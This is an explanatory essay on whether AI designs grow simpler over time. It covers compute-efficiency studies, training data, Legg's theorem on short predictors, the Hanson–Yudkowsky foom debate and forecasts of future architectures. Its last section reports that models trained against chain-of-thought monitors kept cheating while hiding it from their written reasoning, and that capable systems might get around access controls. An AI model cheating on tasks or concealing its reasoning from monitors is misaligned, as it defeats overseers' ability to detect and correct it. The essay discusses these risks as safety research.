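A simpler design can be more or less efficient than a complicated one. KataGo had more parts than the plain AlphaZero method but needed about a fiftieth of the training compute. SimpleFold has fewer parts than AlphaFold 2 but takes longer on short proteins. GRPO is simpler than PPO and needs fewer training resources.

Mixture-of-experts large language models are another example of a more complicated design that saves compute. They divide part of the network into sections and run only a few of them for each token. This requires an extra mechanism to choose the sections, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate, based on earlier studies, that the design cuts training compute roughly in half.

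### How much progress came from a few changes

Language models needed 22,000 times less training compute in 2023 than in 2012 to reach the same performance, according to an influential estimate that excludes hardware improvements. Gundlach and colleagues found that two changes produced most of the gain they could account for. If the gain had come from hundreds of small additions instead, a plain design would have little chance of keeping up.

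They first tested individual components of a small transformer, including its activation function, its way of rescaling internal values and the algorithm that adjusts its weights. Most changes saved less than a factor of two. They then trained networks of several sizes to see whether the savings grew with scale. Their measure was the loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Part of the loss is unavoidable because nobody can predict text perfectly. They set this part at 1.9 and fitted the rest with

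loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where C is the training compute, and A and α are constants for each type of network. For a modern transformer, α was 0.093, and for an LSTM, an older type of network, it was 0.067. Ten times the compute therefore reduces the avoidable loss by about 19 percent in a transformer and 14 percent in an LSTM.

Because of this difference, the transformer's advantage grows with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to get the avoidable loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to get it down to 2.5. A transformer with its components changed back to older versions had an α of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's. The newer components saved compute, but by about the same factor at every size the team tested.

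The other large change corrected a rule for dividing compute between a bigger network and more training text. Under the rule that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, a developer with ten times the compute would use a network 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as much text. The "Chinchilla" study of 2022 found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. Kaplan's team had misjudged the best division partly because their experiments were small. The correction made large models more efficient without adding any parts.

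Gundlach and colleagues extended their results to the compute budgets of 2023:

| Change | Reduction in training compute | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better division between network size and text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 times | 100% |

The shares are based on logarithms because the reductions multiply. The estimate of 22,000 is 6.5 times this total. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, many small innovations or errors in their own extrapolation could explain the gap.

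The total is very uncertain because their largest network had only 29 million parameters, and they extrapolated their curves from around 10^16 operations to 10^22. If the difference between the two values of α were up to 25 percent smaller or larger, and the curves still matched the measurements at 10^16, the total could range from 485 to 35,860. They also acknowledge that LSTMs might do better with more tuning, since researchers have spent years tuning transformers. The conclusion that two changes dominate is less sensitive to these uncertainties than the exact figures are.

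The results help explain why the first design to succeed may not be the one that lasts. A team with little compute sees only a modest benefit from a design like the transformer, and a specialized addition may look equally good. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some designs could even perform worse at small scale but better at large scale. Researchers can't recognize such a design until they have enough compute to test it at large scale.

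### Complexity in the training data

The networks may have changed less than the text they learn from. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on different combinations of the two and tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. At 10^19 training operations, improvements in the data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and improvements in the models reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

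The 2019 collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, developers of such collections started with much more of the web and trained separate classifiers to predict which pages would help a model most. So a network can look almost as simple as its predecessor even though the software that prepares its training text is far more complex. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress may come from better data, and that much of the measured gain may come from scaling up a few changes.

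The comparison may undervalue changes to the models. Patel and Han think those changes helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, because they prevented the runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Small experiments don't measure that benefit. Careful filtering of training text may also matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from lower-quality text.

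### A limit on short prediction programs

Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that no very short program can learn everything, even with unlimited data and computing time, so a program that general can't move all of its complexity into training data and compute.

Legg considers endless sequences of 0s and 1s that a computer program can generate. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor is a program that reads the sequence so far and guesses the next digit. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg proves that any predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n.

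The proof builds a sequence that defeats the predictor:

1. Ask the predictor for its first guess, and write down the opposite digit.
2. Show it that digit, ask for its next guess, and again write down the opposite.
3. Continue forever. The predictor gets every digit wrong, so it never learns this sequence.
4. The program that writes the sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a short instruction to reverse each guess. The sequence is therefore hardly more complex than the predictor.
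5. If the predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, this one must have a complexity above n. The predictor's own complexity must then be at least n, minus the length of the short instruction.

Suppose a predictor first guesses 0 and afterward always guesses that the last digit will repeat, and each digit of the sequence is the opposite of its guess. Its first guess is 0, so the sequence starts with 1. It then guesses 1, so the next digit is 0, and the sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. The pattern is very simple, but the predictor is wrong every time. A cleverer predictor could learn this pattern, but the same procedure would produce a different sequence that the cleverer predictor gets wrong every time.

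Legg also showed that a predictor only slightly more complex than n is enough. It runs all programs of up to n digits in parallel and predicts using one whose output matches the sequence so far. Some of those programs stop producing digits, and the predictor can't compute in general which ones will. Its designer therefore has to build in the number of programs that continue forever, which takes about n digits to write and can't be learned from any amount of data from the sequence.

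This is consistent with the success of short learning programs such as AlphaZero's. The theorem limits predictors that can learn every sequence up to some complexity, but a short predictor can still learn many sequences far more complex than itself. For example, a short program that looks for repetition can learn a sequence that repeats the same million random digits forever, because it gets the digits from the data. A neural network similarly stores in its weights what it learned from games or text, so the trained system is much longer than the program that trained it.

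The sequences that require a complex predictor are also extremely slow to compute. Legg proves that one short, fixed program can learn any sequence whose first n digits some program can write in fewer than 2^n steps once n is large enough. Even very slow programs meet that condition, so the theorem probably covers nearly every sequence that anyone would want a computer to learn.

But the short program that Legg uses would be useless in practice. After reading n digits, it tries every program of up to n digits for 2^(n+1) steps each, which could mean about 2^202 steps, or 6 × 10^60, after only 100 digits. Like Shannon's program for perfect chess, it is short because it does almost all the work at run time.

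### When hand-designed parts return

Tight limits on run-time compute often bring complicated parts back. Stockfish evaluates hundreds of millions of positions per second, so its network has to be extremely fast. It uses a design introduced by shogi programmers, in which each move changes only part of the network's calculation and the program reuses the rest. Stockfish's developers also trained version 19 with a technique that prepares the network to use less precise numbers, which are faster to process. In the same version, they added pawn patterns as inputs. A larger network might learn these patterns itself, but it would slow the search.

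Language models face a similar problem with long texts. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the original transformer could in principle read text of any length, but beyond a fairly short length its memory demands left the chips almost idle. A 2019 variant made longer texts practical but performed somewhat worse. Later, more elaborate variants recovered most of the lost performance while keeping memory use low.

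Designers also add parts back when data is scarce. AlphaFold 2's built-in geometry and KataGo's extra predictions let a network learn more from each example, and HRM and TRM needed altered copies of the few puzzles they had for training.

Even language models could run short of data. Patel and Han note that the recent public collections they studied mostly select from the same archive of web pages, and that better selection from a fixed archive can help only so much. They didn't test artificial training text, which may extend the supply.

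Researchers also bring parts back when answers are hard to check. A simple program was enough to check R1-Zero's answers in mathematics and code, but DeepSeek had to add reward models to make R1 helpful. Researchers have also brought back step graders for tasks with many actions, where a check at the end may not show which actions helped.

Mathematical proofs in ordinary language are also hard to check, so NVIDIA's olympiad system needed panels of models to check them. Using Lean instead moves the difficulty to translating the mathematics into Lean, and Magenta needed extra models for that step.

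## Predicting future AI designs from current ones

Anyone forecasting AI has to start from the current complicated system and guess what will follow. Two well-known guesses are old enough to check, and both overestimated what later programs would need.

### Hofstadter's chess player and Lenat's facts

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked whether there would ever be chess programs that could beat anyone. He guessed that no program built only for chess would do so. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence and moods, and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry.

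The chess programs of the 1970s relied on looking ahead, and after decades of work a computer champion still seemed at least ten years away. Strong human players didn't seem to look much further ahead than weak ones, but they saw more in the position. This gave Hofstadter some reason for his conclusion that the ability the programs lacked was close to general intelligence.

Deep Blue proved Hofstadter's guess wrong with more search and more chess knowledge. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis already considered the guess disproved after the 1996 match, even though Kasparov won it. He pointed out that Deep Blue couldn't answer the simplest questions about chess, such as whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. But Davis also thought the match supported Hofstadter's deeper point, because Kasparov had won by stepping back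 from the game, working out where the machine was weak and exploiting it.

Hofstadter later responded, in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, that Deep Blue reveals nothing about how Kasparov understands a chessboard. That is true, but his earlier guess was about what programs would be able to do, and the strongest chess player of 2026 is still a program that only plays chess.

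Doug Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 because he thought language understanding and machine learning were stuck. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives the example "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence." Here "they" means the police, but it would mean the demonstrators if "feared" were changed to "advocated." Lenat argued that word statistics couldn't settle such cases, though anyone who knows a little about police and demonstrators can. On this view, a program needed common sense to understand text, but had to understand text to acquire common sense.

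Lenat's solution was to have people write Cyc's first million facts by hand. Many were too obvious for any encyclopedia, such as that you have to be awake to eat, or that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter while half a table isn't a table. He expected that from the mid-1990s, Cyc would contain enough knowledge to start learning from text.

By 1995, Doug Lenat's team had spent a person-century on Cyc and entered about a million facts. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described the system as finally ready for use. *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes Yuxi Liu's estimate that the project took 2,000 person-years and $200 million to produce 30 million assertions. In *Cyc*, Liu finds no evidence that the system ever became generally intelligent and adds that the company's secrecy made matters worse. In *Doug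 Lenat, 1950–2023*, the psychologist Gary Marcus calls Cyc neither a success nor a failure and notes that the company was still in business after 40 years.

Cyc was less successful as a forecast of AI design than as a business. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), by Davis, Marcus and three colleagues, reports that by 2019 language models were solving over 90 percent of puzzles like the one about the police. Lenat was right that a capable program has to know an enormous amount, but he mistakenly thought people would have to write down the obvious parts. Networks could learn them from ordinary text, but only with far more text and computation than anyone had in 1984.

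### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began a long debate about whether a single AI system could quickly outgrow the rest of the world, a scenario they called "foom". Part of the debate was about design. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights to be enough for a general system, while Hanson expected progress to need thousands of small insights and much accumulated knowledge, from many makers.

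Hanson admired Cyc for that reason. Yudkowsky thought most of it was empty, and proposed testing a program by replacing every English name in it with a random string and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue would play exactly as before, but Cyc would be left with little more than some counting and logic. Yudkowsky was the better forecaster here, and by 2011 Hanson conceded that Cyc might have too little knowledge or the wrong kind.

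AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games, reopened the argument in October 2017. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky argued that it counted against Hanson's view in three ways. First, the program became stronger without centuries of human Go knowledge. Second, one laboratory built it without buying specialized components from a wider market. Third, Go programs went from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years, without any program improving its own design.

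The Go results support this less strongly than Yudkowsky suggests. AlphaGo Master had already made most of the gains while keeping the human games and handmade features. Yudkowsky also describes the new program as a single network that selects moves, but it relied heavily on tree search. A simple design can give its inventor a sudden advantage, but it is also easier to copy, and DeepMind's lead didn't last. By 2019, Wu's KataGo had overtaken Facebook's reproduction of the method using a small fraction of the computation.

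Hanson replied that simple tools with superhuman results were not new. Computers have long sorted lists better than people, and linear regression makes better predictions than people in many fields. AlphaGo Zero was another such tool. He argued that most real problems need complicated combinations of these tools, and that the hard part is managing the complexity. He cared about systems that could do tasks as varied as those in the world economy, and a program that only plays Go provides little evidence about such systems.

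His reply explains why AlphaGo Zero was weak evidence, but it was still some evidence. Earlier Go programs were complicated combinations of tools, and one learned network replaced much of the combination, so the same might happen in broader systems.

### What would count as evidence

Hanson said the best evidence would be the complexity of the strongest broad systems that exist. He thought the human brain, one such system, was arguably complex. A reader who leaned toward his side said they would change their mind if there were a scientific consensus that the brain is simple and uniform, or a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. Another reader said that in such a record, researchers would try many variations of a design until someone found a way for the system to learn the part they had been adjusting, and then the same thing would happen at a higher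 level.

Yudkowsky noted that Hanson could be right only if the world contains many facts that people took centuries to discover and that an AI couldn't absorb quickly. Evidence that an AI can absorb such facts quickly would count against Hanson's view.

Language models have since provided mixed evidence on both questions. In a few months of training, they absorbed a large share of what people have written, which counts against the assumption Yudkowsky named. But they learned from human writing, and Hanson had always said that accumulated human knowledge would matter most. AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II, also began by learning from human games.

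In 2021, Yudkowsky said he had been unpleasantly surprised by "how little architectural complexity" general systems required. He thought reality had gone even further in his direction than he had argued. But the systems that surprised him used enormous amounts of computation, whereas in 2008 he had guessed that a mind about as smart as a person's could run on a desktop computer of the time. Hanson had expected future AI to depend on vast resources of that kind. He had also estimated that, at past rates, AI might need centuries to match the breadth of human ability, and that estimate has held up less well.

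Hanson's supporters also point to how language models improve. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through many small changes rather than a few big ones. That fits Hanson's view of technology, in which aircraft became useful through hundreds of refinements and no single breakthrough. But the number of changes doesn't show how much each contributed. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the efficiency gain they could explain to two changes, the transformer and a better balance between network size and the amount of training text. The gain they could explain is well below the usual estimate, though, and many small improvements could account for the rest.

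One participant in a 2023 discussion of the debate argued that the first system to reach a new level often contains hacks that later developers strip out. They bet that within two or three years, someone would match GPT-4's performance and computing efficiency with an extremely simple program that added at most two real insights to GPT-3.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, which Meta published in July 2024, describes a standard transformer with minor changes that performed about as well as GPT-4 on many tests. Meta avoided mixture-of-experts layers and complicated reinforcement learning because simpler methods were more stable, though its data preparation was elaborate. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's design or training compute, so outsiders can't check whether Llama 3 was simpler or as efficient.

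Legg's theorem doesn't settle the dispute either, since it allows a short learning program to acquire complexity from its data. Much therefore depends on which parts of a system people count. The program that defines a modern language model is short, which fits Yudkowsky's view, but the trained weights, filtered text and surrounding software are huge, which fits Hanson's.

### Current views of what comes next

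Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Prosaic AI Alignment* (2016) that safety researchers should plan for AI built with roughly the methods that already exist. He thought those methods might be enough, and researchers can run experiments on them now, while nobody can do detailed work on a design that doesn't exist. If existing methods succeed, there may also be less time to prepare than if AI requires a new idea. Even if a new idea arrives, it may use parts of the old methods and share some of their problems.

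This is a sound reason to study current systems, even if a successor is fairly likely. It is a weaker reason to expect a particular safety technique to carry over to the successor.

In *Foom & Doom* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argues that the most powerful AI will come from a method closer to human learning rather than from language models. He expects this method to be fairly simple and to need much less computation to train, so a small group might develop it with little warning. His main evidence is the brain, from which Hanson draws the opposite conclusion. Byrnes notes that the brain runs on about 20 watts, and that humans invented science and technology without a more knowledgeable species to imitate. The cortex also looks broadly similar from region to region, which suggests one general learning method rather than a separate one for each skill.

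The brain shows that efficient learning is possible, but not that researchers are close to finding out how it works. Simpler algorithms can also need more computation. AlphaGo Zero removed human knowledge but needed a huge amount of self-play, while KataGo saved computation by adding parts. Transformers had only a modest advantage over LSTMs in small experiments, so a group with little computing power might discover a successor to current designs and not recognize it.

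Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, also rejects language models as the route to human-level AI, but his alternative has more parts. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposes six modules, including one that predicts the consequences of actions and another that measures how undesirable a situation is. The system would plan by predicting the future in abstract terms, without predicting every word or pixel. He argues that text alone is too narrow a source of training data, because a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as a large language model is trained on.

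LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate as a language model writes. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, the probability that an answer of n tokens stays correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With an error rate of one in a thousand tokens, the formula gives a 37 percent chance of no mistakes after 1,000 tokens and 0.7 percent after 5,000. It assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake, but R1-Zero's accuracy rose as its answers grew longer, partly because it learned to go back and correct itself. This defeats the argument about errors, but not the one about learning from the physical world.

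Others expect today's designs to go much further. *Situational Awareness* (2024), by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues for this by extending trends in training compute, algorithmic efficiency, and what he calls "unhobbling", which includes giving models tools and time to reason. Progress in mathematics and coding since then fits his expectation that the same basic approach would keep improving, but it doesn't rule out a better one. In chess, improvements to handwritten evaluation were still making programs stronger shortly before neural networks replaced it.

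### Whether, which part and when

These forecasts mix three predictions that need different evidence: that a capability will become reachable by simpler means, which part will disappear, and when.

The general prediction that simpler methods will be enough has the best record. Hofstadter and Lenat would both have done better if they had believed it. In seven of the nine pairs of systems compared, the later design reached the earlier one's level, at least approximately or for some tasks. SimpleFold fell short on difficult natural proteins, and chess networks without search came close. But the nine pairs are mostly well-known successes, and a prediction without a deadline can never be proven wrong. The prediction also doesn't specify how much computing power the simpler methods will need, which is what Yudkowsky's 2008 guess about desktop computers got wrong.

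Predicting which part will go is harder. Ablations help, but mainly in one direction:

| Part | Evidence from the earlier system | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| HRM's two modules | An ordinary transformer came within about 5 points | TRM dropped them |
| AlphaFold 2's structure module | A much simpler version did only slightly worse | AlphaFold 3 replaced it |
| PPO's value model | Training went better when it relied less on the value model | R1-Zero did without it |
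| AlphaGo's rollouts | Removing them cost 713 Elo points | AlphaGo Zero dropped them |
| SWE-agent's edit command | Removing it cut the score from 18.0 to 10.3 percent | mini-SWE-agent dropped it |
| AlphaGo's tree search | The policy network alone rated 1,373 points lower | AlphaGo Zero kept it |

Later designs dropped all the parts that contributed little and two of the three that contributed a lot. A small performance loss in an ablation is therefore a reasonable sign that a part will disappear, but a large loss doesn't show that it will last, because a better network or a stronger model can make the part unnecessary.

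Sutton's rule is that later designs drop human knowledge and keep search and learning. It correctly predicts the removal of Deep Blue's scoring rules and AlphaGo's handmade features. It would have misled a forecaster about o1, since R1-Zero matched o1 in mathematics without a tree search. It also would not have predicted Stockfish's new threat inputs or the geometry program that replaced a language model with rules of thumb.

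Timing is the hardest part to predict. The median wait in the nine cases was two years, but guessing two years every time would have been within a factor of two in only five. Even that result overstates the guess's accuracy, because the list leaves out designs that nobody has simplified.

Hardware trends are not enough to predict when a design will be replaced. A 1997 forecast that home computers would match Deep Blue's chess only when they matched its speed would have given too late a date, because the PC programs that reached Kasparov's level around 2006 searched far fewer positions. Forecasts are more accurate when the replacement already exists and only needs to become faster or cheaper. When it depends on an idea nobody has had yet, as AlphaGo Zero still did in 2015, the date is mostly guesswork.

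### Safety methods that depend on a design

A safety method that relies on one feature of a design can stop working when developers change that feature. Chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, depends on models like o1 writing out their reasoning before they act, so that a person or another model can check it for signs of cheating. OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) found that reading this reasoning caught much more cheating than watching the model's actions alone. But a model trained to avoid suspicious reasoning often kept cheating and stopped writing about it.

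Nobody designed this kind of reasoning mainly to make models safe. DeepSeek made R1's reasoning easier to read than R1-Zero's because it wanted a usable product. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced chain-of-thought monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, meaning its written reasoning was a less useful guide to its behavior than before. Astra scored 96.7 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 games in OpenAI's setup with its reasoning effort set to none. Whatever caused the reduced monitorability, a monitor has much less to read when a model does this well without written reasoning.

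Other designs could remove the written reasoning altogether. HRM and TRM repeatedly refine a hidden state and output only an answer. Chess programs have already changed in a similar way. A search program can list the lines of play it examined, but finding signs of look-ahead in a Leela network took a separate research project. Simplification often removes the parts that were easiest for people to inspect, since people wrote them.

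Tools for studying a network's internal values are somewhat more likely to remain useful when designs change than tools that rely on what the model writes. A probe that predicts a later chess move needs access to the internal values but not to any written output, and researchers can train new probes for a new type of network. More detailed methods that trace how particular transformer components interact would need more rebuilding.

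Rules based on training compute also depend on design. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. If language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, a capability that requires 10^25 operations today would require 10^24 in about two and a half years. A successor that needs as little training compute as Byrnes expects could fall far below the threshold from the start. Distillation can also give a small model abilities that a large model needed more compute to learn.

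Tests of behavior depend less on design because they measure only what a system does. Testers can give the same dangerous task to a language model, a system with six modules or a future design. But good results on ordinary tests can hide serious weaknesses, as the Go program KataGo showed when it lost to weak adversaries. Similar attacks worked on a version of KataGo with a different type of network, so it helps to have testers who search for failures, whatever the design.

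Checks on a system's output can also keep working when the system's design changes. Lean's kernel accepts or rejects a proof by the same rules whether a person, AlphaProof or a general language model wrote it. This kind of check works only where people can state exactly what a correct result is.

For most other work, developers can limit what a system is able to do. They can withhold passwords, restrict network access, require a person to approve irreversible actions and keep logs that the system can't edit. These controls apply to any design, though a more capable system may find ways around them that a weaker one would miss. Developers therefore need to retest the controls with each new model, including models that look simpler than the last.
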